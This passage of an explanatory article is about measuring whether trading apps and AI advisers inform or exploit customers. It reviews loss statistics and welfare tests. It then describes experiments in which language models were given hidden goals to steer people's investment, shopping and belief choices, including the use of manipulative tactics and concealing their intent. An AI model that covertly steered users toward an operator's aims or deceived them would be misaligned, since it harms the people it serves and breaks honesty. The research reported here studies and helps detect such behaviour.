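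The comparison around $300 million shows that the list increased buying of certain small companies. The 4.7 percent is a separate result, averaged over all the buying rushes, many of which had other causes, so it does not measure how much the list cost customers. Almost three quarters of the rushes coincided with rushes among retail investors generally, most of whom never saw Robinhood's list.

The figure is not a typical customer's loss either, because Barber and colleagues could see how many people held a stock but not when each person bought or sold. They also found no reliable difference between the performance of Robinhood customers as a whole and that of standard benchmarks. The two findings are compatible if the rushes involved a small part of customers' money. Someone who put 2 percent of a portfolio into such stocks and lost 4.7 percent on them would lose less than 0.1 percent overall.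 Comparing purchases with a benchmark can therefore reveal losses too small to notice in a customer's total return, but researchers need individual accounts to find out how much those purchases affected that return.

### Counting large losses

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a feature leads 990 customers to gain £10 each and ten to lose £990 each, the average change is zero. Losing £990 might still be a disaster for those ten, depending on what they could afford.

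For this reason, some researchers and regulators compare losses with income or wealth, as Gathergood and colleagues did by counting losses above 2 percent of income. Counting also prevents one person with an enormous gain or loss from dominating the result, because each customer either passes the threshold or does not. But the threshold is arbitrary, and the count would not change if a feature increased many people's losses from 1.5 to 1.9 percent of income.

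In India, about 1.58 million people in Patankar and Rath's sample lost more than ₹100,000 each in the year to March 2026. They were about a fifth of the traders but accounted for 90 percent of losing traders' total losses. About three quarters of the traders whose income the researchers knew had declared less than ₹500,000 a year, so losing more than ₹100,000 would take over a fifth of their annual income.

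Brokers can track such losses as they happen. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026), a review by Australia's markets regulator of firms that sell contracts for difference (CFDs), describes one broker's "vulnerable client dashboard", which updated every two hours and showed customers' losses in total and as a share of the wealth they had reported when they joined. Most of the firms did little or nothing to monitor how their customers fared until ASIC intervened.

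### What official loss rates can tell us

Regulators often publish the share of customers who lose money. In India, 87.7 percent of individuals who traded equity derivatives in the year to March 2026 lost money after costs, and 82.1 percent lost money before costs. The difference is roughly 440,000 people whose profits were smaller than their costs, according to Outlook Money. In Australia, 68 percent of retail CFD customers lost money in the year to June 2024. Their net losses were A$458 million, including A$73 million in fees.

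These rates show that the products are dangerous for most of their users. They are much weaker evidence about any app or feature, because no control condition shows how the same people would have done without it.

Market movements also affect the rates. Individual traders in India made about ₹21 billion on futures (agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) in a quarter when the main share index rose about 9 percent, and lost about ₹81 billion in a quarter when it fell about 15 percent. Results for options depended less on the market, and individuals lost money on them in almost every quarter.

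A change in who trades can have a similar effect. The share of Indian traders who lost money fell from 90.9 to 87.7 percent in a year, but the number of traders also fell by about 20 percent. Patankar and Rath warn that the lower rate does not necessarily mean people traded better.

A high loss rate doesn't prove that a product is a bad bet. Suppose ten people each pay $10 for an option, and one option pays out $100 while the rest expire worthless. Ninety percent of the buyers have lost money, but the average loss is zero. To rule out an average loss of zero, a regulator has to publish the size of gains and losses as well as their frequency. The Indian figures rule it out, since the average trader lost about ₹117,000 after costs.

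ASIC concluded that the more clients trade, the more they lose. Among clients with the fewest positions, 59 percent lost money before fees and 64 percent after them. Among those with more than 50 positions a month, the shares were 70 and 76 percent. This pattern could appear even if every trade were equally bad, so it doesn't show that active clients made worse decisions. Someone who makes a single even-money bet with a 48 percent chance of winning has a 52 percent chance of losing money. After 101 such bets, the chance of being behind is about 66 percent, because luck is less likely to offset the expected loss over many bets. To compare the quality of decisions, researchers should look at the expected cost of each trade.

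### Losses without manipulation, and gains with it

Suppose a customer reads and understands a warning that 68 percent of retail clients lose money on CFDs, then stakes $100 that she can afford to lose, and loses it. Nothing in this example suggests that anyone worsened her reasoning.

A loss caused by a message is not necessarily a sign of manipulation. In a hypothetical randomized experiment, 1,000 people receive a clear and balanced lesson on options. Fifty of them then try trading options, and 44 lose money, in line with the Indian loss rate. If nobody in the control group takes up options, the researchers will correctly find that the lesson caused 44 people to lose money. But the lesson may also have helped all 1,000 better understand what options are.

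Manipulated users can also make money, so a measure based on losses can miss the manipulation. For example, an AI adviser might invent a takeover rumor that leads 1,000 customers to buy the company's shares. If the price has a 55 percent chance of rising over the next month, a study of their returns will probably find that they made money. Adding more customers would not make the study more reliable, because all their returns depend on the same share price. In a milder example from the FCA's experiment, the prize-draw group earned 1.0 point more than the control group, almost certainly by chance, although the feature had led them to make extra trades that they should not have expected to profit from.

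Losses matter more directly for exploitation, which requires that the customer ends up worse off by their own goals. A customer who wanted an exciting evening and paid $50 in trading costs for it may have got what they wanted, while one who was saving for retirement and lost the same $50 did not. The broker's accounts look the same in both cases, so an investigator has to know what each customer wanted. The evidence for this should preferably date from before the trading began, because people who have lost money may later say they only did it for fun.

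Brokers often ask about goals when a customer opens an account, but the answers may not be reliable. ASIC found questionnaires that listed several aims suited to CFD trading but grouped various others into a single catch-all answer. Some also prompted applicants to change their answers. An investigator should check how the broker asked the question before using the answers to decide whether a loss went against a customer's goals.

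## Tests that tell informing from exploiting

Exploitation requires that the operator gains while customers end up worse off by their own goals, so an investigator can look for it by measuring changes in both user welfare and revenue. The change in user welfare is how much better or worse a customer's choice is than the one they would have made without the interaction, judged by their own goals and the best information available at the time. The change in revenue is how much more or less the operator earns as a result.

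Of the two funds from earlier, fund A charges 1.5 percent a year and fund B charges 0.1 percent. If each customer is saving £10,000 for retirement and the funds are otherwise equally good bets, a customer who picks A can expect to be about £140 a year worse off. The broker's instruction to favor A raised the share of customers choosing it from 22 to 34 percent, so it cost customers an average of £16.80 a year each (12 percent of £140). If the broker earns £70 a year more from a customer in A than from one in B, it gained £8.40 a year per customer.

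Trading frequency would not distinguish informing from exploiting here, because every customer buys one fund either way. Losses would help little, because both funds make money in a good year and lose it in a bad one. Comparing the customers' results with the broker's also helps explain a bad outcome. If both end up worse off, the software probably just works badly, but if customers lose while the broker gains, exploitation is a serious possibility.

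The pair doesn't show how the assistant changed anyone's mind, so it can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Most of the tests below provide evidence about that process by changing one part of the interaction at a time.

### Judging a choice by the customer's own goals

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. This fails when the same customer picks fund A while chatting with an assistant and fund B while reading a page of fees. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) separates the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as its timing, its wording or which option is the default. Under its rule, B is better than A for a person only if they never choose A when B is available, whatever the circumstances, so the rule gives no answer when their choices conflict.

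Researchers can sometimes work out what a person wants by discarding choices the person made while misunderstanding the options. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, American visitors to Britain look only left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out isn't evidence that they want to be run over, because they mistakenly think the road is clear.

Suppose a customer picks fund A in the chat, but picks fund B from the page, over the phone and again a day later. If all four choices count, neither fund is better. But if the customer believed just after the chat that A charged 0.1 percent, we have good reason to discard the chat choice, and the other three favor B.

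Bernheim and Rangel also mention discarding choices that people made in situations that confuse or manipulate them. An investigator testing for manipulation can't give manipulation as the reason for discarding a choice, because that would assume the answer. The investigator can instead cite the customer's mistake about the fee, which is independent evidence.

A customer who has never noticed the fee may be satisfied, so asking customers how satisfied they are is a simpler test but can miss exploitation. Bernheim also argues, in a separate paper, that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

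### Why more use can mean better or worse

Even a company that only wants to please its users can harm them if it judges success by how much they use its product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this with a model of someone looking through items on a platform. After each item, there is a probability q that the person still wants more. There is also a probability p that an item is so tempting that the person goes on to the next one automatically, whether or not they want to. Each wanted item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth w elsewhere. If the person uses the platform at all, then on average:

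items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − w)/(1 − q) − pw/(1 − p)

In each formula, the left term covers the time when the person wants to be there, and the right term covers the time when they are there only out of temptation. The table shows the results for v = 2 and w = 1.

| Version of the platform | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
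| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Harder to stop using | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 3 |

Both changes raise use by 40 percent, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A company that measures only use can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the platform harder to stop using, use reaches ten items when p is about 0.83. At that point the platform is worth nothing to the user, and any further increase makes them quit altogether.

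Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. In the example, users of the harder-to-quit version would say they had wanted to view five items, two fewer than they did. They warn against simply minimizing this regret, because someone who avoids a useful platform entirely has nothing to regret. Their model is about media rather than trading, but checking prices or scrolling through a list of popular stocks could easily work the same way.

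### Changing the message or its aim

To find out whether a message works by informing people, researchers can remove the information and keep the prompt. A random half of customers receive "Company F has fallen 5 percent today", and the other half receive only "Check your portfolio", at the same moment and with the same sound and button. If the original works mainly by informing people, the stripped-down message should lose most of its effect. If the effect remains, the interruption was probably enough to cause the trades. The FCA's notifications raised trading by 11 percent even though they were close to the stripped-down version, since past prices in that experiment did not predict future ones.

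This test can make a useful message look empty, because the bare prompt may lead people to open the app and find the same information themselves, so researchers should record which pages people open. The test can also make a harmful message look informative. A message containing a false takeover rumor would lose its effect if the broker removed the rumor, so someone has to check whether the information was true and relevant.

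An investigator who can edit an assistant's instructions can also reverse the operator's aim, for example by telling the assistant to favor fund B instead of fund A. The fees and the customers' goals stay the same, so an assistant that mainly informs should lead similar customers to similar choices under either instruction. If 34 percent choose A under one instruction and 12 percent under the other, the operator's aim determines many of the choices. Researchers who give a language model a hidden goal and compare it with a neutral version run part of this test.

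Honest persuasion can also produce a large difference, because the assistant can make true arguments for either fund. To rule this out, the investigator should check what customers know about both funds after the conversation. A small difference may be misleading too. If the broker trained the model to favor A, the assistant may recommend A under both instructions because a new line in the prompt may not undo the training.

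Disclosing the assistant's aim tests whether its influence depends on hiding that aim. Before the conversation, a random half of customers read: "We earn more if you choose fund A, and we have told this assistant to favor it." If the assistant informs people, customers whom fund A suits should still choose it after reading the notice. If it relies on concealment, fund A should be less popular among customers who read the notice than among those who didn't, especially where fund B suits them better.

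Disclosure may make people distrust even good advice, in which case an honest assistant would lose influence too. General distrust would reduce purchases of A among all customers, while better judgement would reduce them mainly among customers whom A does not suit. Some manipulation also still works after disclosure. A customer may know that a countdown clock is meant to hurry them and still feel hurried.

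### Letting customers reconsider or switch the feature off

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) distinguishes features that are simply engaging from addictive ones, which people would prefer not to have if they chose in advance. Both increase use, but only the addictive ones reduce long-run well-being. Researchers can tell them apart by looking at what people choose when they aren't facing the temptation.

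One test is to delay the decision. The broker holds each order for a day, sends no further messages, and then asks the customer to confirm it. It does the same with orders from a control group, because some people change their minds anyway. Customers who acted on useful information should mostly confirm their orders. If the feature worked through excitement or urgency, more customers should cancel.

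Allcott and colleagues used shorter delays in an experiment on social media. Participants set daily time limits for their apps. When they reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it. The idea is that people feel less temptation when deciding what to do several minutes from now than when deciding what to do right away. The researchers consider the best length of delay an open question.

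A delay is a poor test for deception, because a customer who doesn't know about a fee today probably won't know about it tomorrow. A delay can also make good information look bad if the price moves before the order goes through. If orders lapse unless customers confirm them, some will lapse because customers forgot, so the broker should also test a version in which orders go ahead unless customers cancel.

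The delayed choice may not be the one that should count. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people would trust the delayed choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the choice made in the moment because only then does the person fully appreciate the reward. Asking people which choice should count doesn't settle this, because their answer may also depend on when they are asked. The problem matters little for a retirement fund, whose benefits are decades away whenever the choice is made, but it matters more for a trade that someone makes for fun.

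The broker can also test whether customers would give up money to switch the feature off. It gives them a list of choices, such as a month without notifications or £1 in cash, then a month without notifications or £2, and carries out one of their answers at random so that they have a reason to be honest. The broker can use a second list to measure how much customers would pay to keep the notifications. Most customers should want to keep a feature that informs them, but some should give up money to be rid of one that tempts them into trades they regret.

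*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used lists like these with about 2,000 American adults to value a tool for setting time limits on social media and other apps. On average, people gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access to it. Limits were optional, but 78 percent of people set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Access reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. The paper estimates that self-control problems caused 31 percent of use, though the participants were not representative of American adults.

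People won't pay to avoid a problem they don't know they have. Participants without the tool underestimated their future use by about 4 percent, even after being reminded of their recent use. Someone who believes a misleading adviser is honest may even pay to keep that adviser.

People who pay to limit or remove a feature may still want to keep the product. Allcott and colleagues (2026) estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or some $20 billion a year across the United States. But they also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

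A person's payment may also depend on what everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that college students benefited from TikTok and Instagram by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given. Including the harm to people who don't use the platforms, such as being left out, turned the benefit into a loss. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with more than 1,000 American students, in which users were willing to pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks.

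A trader might pay to keep an app's social feed because friends use it, but pay more to have it removed for everyone. A broker testing a leaderboard or feed should therefore ask customers how much they would pay to switch it off both for themselves alone and for everyone.

### Looking at who changes and who gains

Customers who know less have more to learn, so useful information should affect them strongly. A large effect on beginners is therefore not a bad sign in itself, and researchers need to look at its direction. They can test customers' knowledge before the experiment, then compare beginners' choices with those of knowledgeable people who have similar goals and finances. Suppose 10 percent of knowledgeable savers choose fund A, compared with 30 percent of beginners who have no assistant. An assistant that informs beginners should bring their figure closer to 10 percent. If the figure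 rises to 45 percent instead, the assistant is probably exploiting their lack of knowledge.

The University of Toronto's announcement, *Research shows gamified investment sites have risks for novice investors*, partly fits this pattern, since it describes gamification as making little difference to people who know what they are doing. In the FCA's experiment, the leaderboard seems to have moved people with low financial literacy further from the best strategy, which was to trade very little.

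Lack of knowledge is only one source of vulnerability, and the people who seem safest may react most. The WAGER's *How does problem gambling relate to stock market trading intensity and volatility* summarizes a simulated trading study in which volatile prices had the strongest effects on participants with no gambling risk. The benchmark can also mislead if knowledgeable customers want different things than beginners do. If they choose riskier products because they can afford to lose money, beginners would be wrong to copy them.

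Researchers can also compare the assistant's effects on different groups of customers. Before the experiment, they sort customers by whether the promoted product suits the goals and finances those customers have described. Afterwards, they calculate the changes in welfare and revenue for each group. They use groups because nobody can observe what an individual would have done without the assistant. The extra revenue should come mainly from customers whom the product suits if the assistant informs people, but much of it should come from the other customers if the assistant exploits people.

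This comparison only works if we count everything customers receive. A £20 fee for good tax advice looks like a £20 transfer from customer to broker if we leave out the value of the advice. Measuring over too short a period can also mislead, because a broker may offer a product cheaply for six months and then raise the price. The result is also weak evidence of how the assistant persuaded customers, since it could tell lies that happen to sell people the right product.

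### Two assistants that raise trading equally

Suppose a broker randomly gives customers assistant X, assistant Y or no assistant, and instructs both assistants to encourage trading. Suppose also that customers average 10 trades a year without an assistant and 12 with either X or Y. An experiment that counted only trades would find no difference between X and Y.

X mostly persuades people to move idle savings into a cheap fund. Judged by the goals they described beforehand, customers gain an average of £40 a year, and the broker earns an extra £5 from each. Y mostly persuades people to buy options, which costs them an average of £30 a year before counting any enjoyment and earns the broker an extra £18. The broker then runs tests to find out how the assistants produce these results. Each test uses a new random group, because someone who has read a disclosure, for example, may react differently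 to later tests.

| Test | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the information but keep the prompt | 0.4 of the 2 extra trades remain | 1.7 of the 2 extra trades remain |
| Reverse the aim, to discourage trading | 11.6 trades a year | 8.8 trades a year |
| Disclose the aim | 1.3 of the 2 extra trades remain | 1.1 of the 2 extra trades remain |
| Hold orders for a day (6% canceled with no assistant) | 7% canceled | 26% canceled |
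| Offer a paid way to switch it off | Customers would pay £1.40 a month to keep it | Customers would pay £1.10 a month to keep it |
| Look at beginners (50% match the choices of knowledgeable customers with no assistant) | 64% match | 39% match |
| Compare who gained | 85% of extra revenue comes from groups that gained | 20% of extra revenue comes from groups that gained |

Y keeps most of its effect when all information is removed, and its customers abandon a quarter of their orders after a day's thought. Reversing each system's aim has a large effect on Y's customers but a small one on X's, because X still gives people the same facts about their savings. Y also moves beginners' choices away from those of knowledgeable people who are otherwise like them.

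Disclosure barely distinguishes the assistants, because it also puts some customers off X's good advice. Responses to the offer to switch Y off are misleading, because its customers don't realize what their extra trades cost. The broker therefore repeats the offer with new groups after showing them the average yearly gain or cost. X's customers would still pay to keep it, but Y's would now pay 90p a month to have it switched off.

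### When customers trade for fun

The broker could reply that Y's customers enjoy trading options and accept the cost, as people pay to go to the cinema. There is good evidence that many people enjoy trading. Dorn and Sengmueller (2007), in *Trading as Entertainment*, matched survey answers from more than 1,000 clients of a German discount broker with their trading records. Clients who strongly agreed that "games are only fun when money is involved" traded 24 percent of their portfolio a month, twice the rate of those who strongly disagreed.

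Almost all of that difference came from trades with no obvious practical purpose, such as selling one stock and buying another within three weeks. Trading to save, raise cash or rebalance was about the same in both groups, at around 5 percent of the portfolio a month. Dorn and Sengmueller caution against concluding that active trading makes people worse off merely because it costs them money. The Irish Times' *Stock market is no place for cheap thrills* describes a Dutch survey of 5,500 brokerage clients in which almost 40 percent named "entertainment and gambling" as their most important objective.

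Some heavy trading seems to come from mistaken beliefs instead. *Taming the Bias Zoo* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 10,000 Chinese investors and compared many possible explanations of how much they traded. A taste for gambling and a belief in having better information than others stood out. We should respect the taste for gambling as a preference, but the belief can be wrong. Low financial literacy did not explain heavy trading, which is another reason not to treat a lack of knowledge as the only sign of vulnerability.

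Liu and colleagues also showed a random half of the investors an illustrated message about how the costs of frequent trading reduce returns, but it did not change how much they traded. The investors may have already known and accepted the costs, or they may have thought their information was good enough to overcome them. A warning that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that people have knowingly accepted a risk.

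The objection is right that welfare should include enjoyment. Y's trades cost £30 a year, but customers who knew this would pay only £10.80 a year to switch Y off. If that amount reflects what people really want, the average customer gets about £19.20 worth of enjoyment a year from the trades, and the loss in welfare is £10.80 rather than £30. Some customers may enjoy the trades so much that they are better off with Y.

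But people who enjoy trading in general may not enjoy the trades an assistant adds. A person might enjoy ten trades a year and get nothing from the next two. The German records end in 2000, long before trading apps had confetti, so those clients evidently enjoyed trading without it. Frequent traders may not be having much fun, either. In the survey of young men that Chepkova reports, daily traders felt like failures about twice as often as men who traded less, though we don't know whether trading caused this.

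Enjoying a risk also doesn't mean accepting a false account of it. Someone who loves roulette is still cheated if the casino lies about the odds. If Y tells customers that its options usually make money when they usually lose money, and the claim worsens customers' reasoning about what to buy, Y manipulates even those who enjoy the options. To argue that customers accepted the risk, the broker would need to show that they knew roughly what they stood to lose and still wanted the trades.

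### Whether these tests are paternalistic

Bernheim and Rangel's approach to measuring welfare avoids, in most cases, replacing other people's values with the researchers' own. Researchers would be doing that if they counted every options trade as a harm because they thought options unwise. The approach discards a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the alternatives, and it judges that choice by other choices the same person made. By this standard, someone who understands that an option will probably expire worthless and still wants it has not made a mistake.

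They allow more paternalism when almost none of a person's choices are reliable, as with young children or people with severe dementia. In those cases they suggest using the choices of similar people whose reasoning is sound. Comparing beginners with knowledgeable customers is a milder version of this approach, so researchers who make this comparison should check the result against the choices the beginners themselves make after learning about the product.

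Evidence that a feature harms some customers also doesn't mean a regulator should ban it for everyone. In the social media experiment, self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Allcott and colleagues therefore prefer tools that let people choose how much help they want. A broker could, for example, let customers switch off notifications or set a limit on their daily trades.

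The hardest cases involve customers who understand the costs, happily trade at midnight, and would have paid that morning to stop themselves. Their choices conflict, and neither rests on a factual mistake. Researchers could calculate the change in welfare using each choice and report both results. If one is positive and the other negative, they should not claim that the feature exploited these customers.

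## Experiments in which an AI tries to steer people's choices

Several research teams have run parts of these tests on language models. They give a model an aim, let it talk to people who don't know about the aim, and measure what those people then believe or choose. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the experiment closest to a broker's AI adviser. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering investments, health supplements and public policy.

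### The investment task

The 3,309 people in the finance studies believed they were testing an AI-driven investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 between two invented funds. In the American and British versions, the stable fund invested in 500 large companies and might gain about 8 percent in a good year or lose about 2 percent in a bad one. The risky fund invested in young technology companies and might gain or lose 25 percent or more.

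The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. Two of the groups had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which tried to move their money toward a fund the researchers had picked. For explicit steering, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For non-explicit steering, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. The third group had no AI and instead turned over six cards with analysts' arguments, three for one fund and three against the other.

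Everyone then divided the money again and could ask to discuss the plan with a professional adviser. Finally, they chose whether to stake an extra bonus of about $1 on their plan. The bonus would double if the plan gained more than 5 percent in a replay of past markets, halve if it lost more than 5 percent, and otherwise stay the same. Participants learned only at the end that there was no replay.

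| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards | Odds ratios against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched most of their money to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% | 3.44 and 3.05 |
| Already favored the promoted fund and moved at least half of the rest into it | 49% | 42% | 17% | 4.76 and 3.53 |
| Staked some of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | 1.52 and 1.38 |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | 1.20 and 1.16 |

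Both AI groups differed significantly from the cards group on every outcome except asking to see an adviser. People were 1.9 times as likely to switch funds after explicit steering as after reading the cards (an odds ratio of 3.44).

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health, but they acknowledge that this ranking depends partly on how persuasive the comparison cards were. Among people who already leaned toward the promoted option, explicit steering strengthened the preference of 49 percent in finance, 56 percent in public policy and 59 percent in health. The cards did so for 17, 47 and 58 percent. The AI therefore influenced the smallest share of these people in finance, but its advantage over the cards was largest there because the finance cards were much less persuasive than the others. Among people who initially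 leaned the other way, the AI did have its highest success rate in finance.

The cards were also as one-sided as the AI, so the experiment shows what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading, but not what the AI's hidden aim adds. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that talked to the same model with no hidden aim.

Some of the difference probably comes from the format. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI changed political opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message the AI had written. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing the technical details may have led people in the finance task to engage with them more deeply, in which case the experiment partly measured learning.

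People can also act on AI advice without learning much. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant usually recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. In the Gemini experiment, a short quiz on the two funds before and after the conversation would have helped show whether users had learned anything.

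The rise in staking is not good evidence of harm. According to the American and British descriptions, a plan entirely in the stable fund would double the bonus in a good year and leave it unchanged in a bad one. A plan entirely in the risky fund would double or halve it, so if good and bad years were equally likely, a $1 stake would be worth $1.25 on average. Most people who didn't mind a small risk should therefore have staked the bonus, and people who talked to the AI were more likely to do so. The measure also counts people who staked their bonus on a plan that the AI failed to change.

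### Tactics and their effects

The researchers also measured how often Gemini used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. An LLM judge (a language model that labels other models' responses) found at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of responses under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. The researchers used the judge only on the public policy conversations, because they had checked its accuracy only on that subject, so we don't know how often Gemini used these tactics to promote a fund.

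Explicit steering more than tripled the number of responses containing a tactic, but this made little difference to what people did. In public policy, the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. For example, the odds ratios for signing a petition were 1.34 and 1.25. Across all three subjects, nine of the 12 comparisons between the AI groups showed no significant difference. The other three, which favored explicit steering, were the strengthening of preferences in finance and two changes of preference in health. The tactics may therefore help in some settings, though explicit steering also lacked the instruction not to deceive.

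People changed their beliefs and behavior less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more often where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust these correlations for the number of tests, and revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

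Neither measure can identify manipulation by itself. The list of tactics does not include leaving out relevant facts, so an adviser that never mentioned a fund's fees could score zero. The measure of influence can also count people who changed their minds for good reasons, so the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between tactics and influence in conversations about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Each of their 1,035 participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. In most groups, the model had a hidden aim that was either harmful or meant to help. Among existing scoring methods, a general rating of persuasiveness best tracked the size of the change, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between people. The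 researchers then asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The best model was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting that nobody would change.

### Purchases with a best option

Neither fund in the DeepMind study was the right choice for everyone, so switching to the promoted fund was not necessarily a mistake. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave people choices that had a best answer. Participants read about a shopper with a budget and a list of needs, then rated four options for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or a place to buy clothes online. One option met the shopper's needs. Of the other three, one probably did not exist, one cost more than the budget, and one had a low initial price but became expensive through recurring fees.

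Each participant then had at least ten exchanges with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the bad options. Its scoring scheme gave it 100 points for success and none if the user preferred the best option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

People switched to a bad option in about 61 percent of cases after talking to the version with only a hidden goal, and in 60 percent after talking to the version with the added tactics. The rate was much lower with the neutral version, although it is listed as 28 percent in the paper's results and 36 percent in its summary. People switched to the best option in 32 percent of cases with the neutral version, compared with about 5 percent with the other two.

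This is better evidence of harmful steering than the DeepMind result. The control was an AI without the hidden goal, so the conversation format cannot explain the difference. The choices can also be judged against the shopper's stated needs, and people with the neutral version met those needs more often. The added tactics seem mainly to have made people suspicious. Without being asked, 29 percent of those who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent for the version with only a hidden goal.

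The study was small, with 233 participants in all and only about 40 in each of the three shopping groups. Participants chose for an imaginary shopper and had no money at stake, so they might have looked more closely at a recurring fee if they had been paying it themselves.

### Steering in both directions

Reversing an assistant's aim shows how much that aim determines people's choices. The DeepMind experiment could have tested this, because the model promoted the stable fund to some people and the risky fund to others. But Akbulut and colleagues combine the results for the two funds, so the 65 percent who switched after explicit steering could, for example, be an average of 85 percent for one fund and 45 percent for the other.

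If the steering had worked only toward the stable fund, that might have been because the conversation taught people about risk. If it had worked about equally well toward either fund, similar people would have ended up with opposite portfolios because of an instruction they never saw. A broker that earned more from the risky fund could use the same model to sell it to people saving for a house.

Such a result still wouldn't prove manipulation, because honest arguments can also persuade people in either direction. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists chose it 86 percent of the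 time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

The specialists had no reason to think either option was wrong, so following the agent was not necessarily bad reasoning. But when asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any of their answers. So an investigator who asked a broker's customers whether an assistant had influenced them could easily get the wrong answer.

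The results are easier to interpret when one of the positions the AI argues for is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models that were allowed to lie argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. They changed the average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it, so customer ratings would be a poor way to find a misleading adviser.

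Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, which suggests that much of their influence had come from false or misleading claims. Researchers could give an AI investment adviser the same instruction and measure how much influence it loses. An adviser that misleads people by selecting true facts could still pass this test.

### A shopping assistant with sponsored products

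Companies have a reason to give a shopping assistant a hidden aim, since sellers will pay for recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of such an aim on 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant chose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or one of five leading language models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these books were no better than the others on average.

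| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with instructions to promote them subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

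The accuracy figure is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a score of zero.

Replacing a search page with an AI conversation did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the AI to sell raised that share by 34 percentage points, and the effect was similar for all five models. Comparing the two AI versions isolates the commercial aim better than the DeepMind cards do, because both versions discussed the same catalog and put the sponsored books first.

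The AI rarely invented facts. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and used warmer language. It also added more caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary the tactics at random. A reviewer who read only the description of the chosen book could miss most of this, so they would have to compare it with how the AI described the alternatives.

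Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had chosen. Each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI created genuine interest in the books rather than superficial compliance.

The test could easily have missed a loss. With about 400 people in each group and 35 percent keeping their books, the minimum detectable effect is about nine percentage points. If the sales instructions changed the choice of 34 in every 100 people and made those people 20 points less likely to keep their book, the share of the whole group keeping their books would fall by only about seven points. People also decided whether to keep their book just after the AI had praised it and before they had read any of it, so they may have overvalued it.

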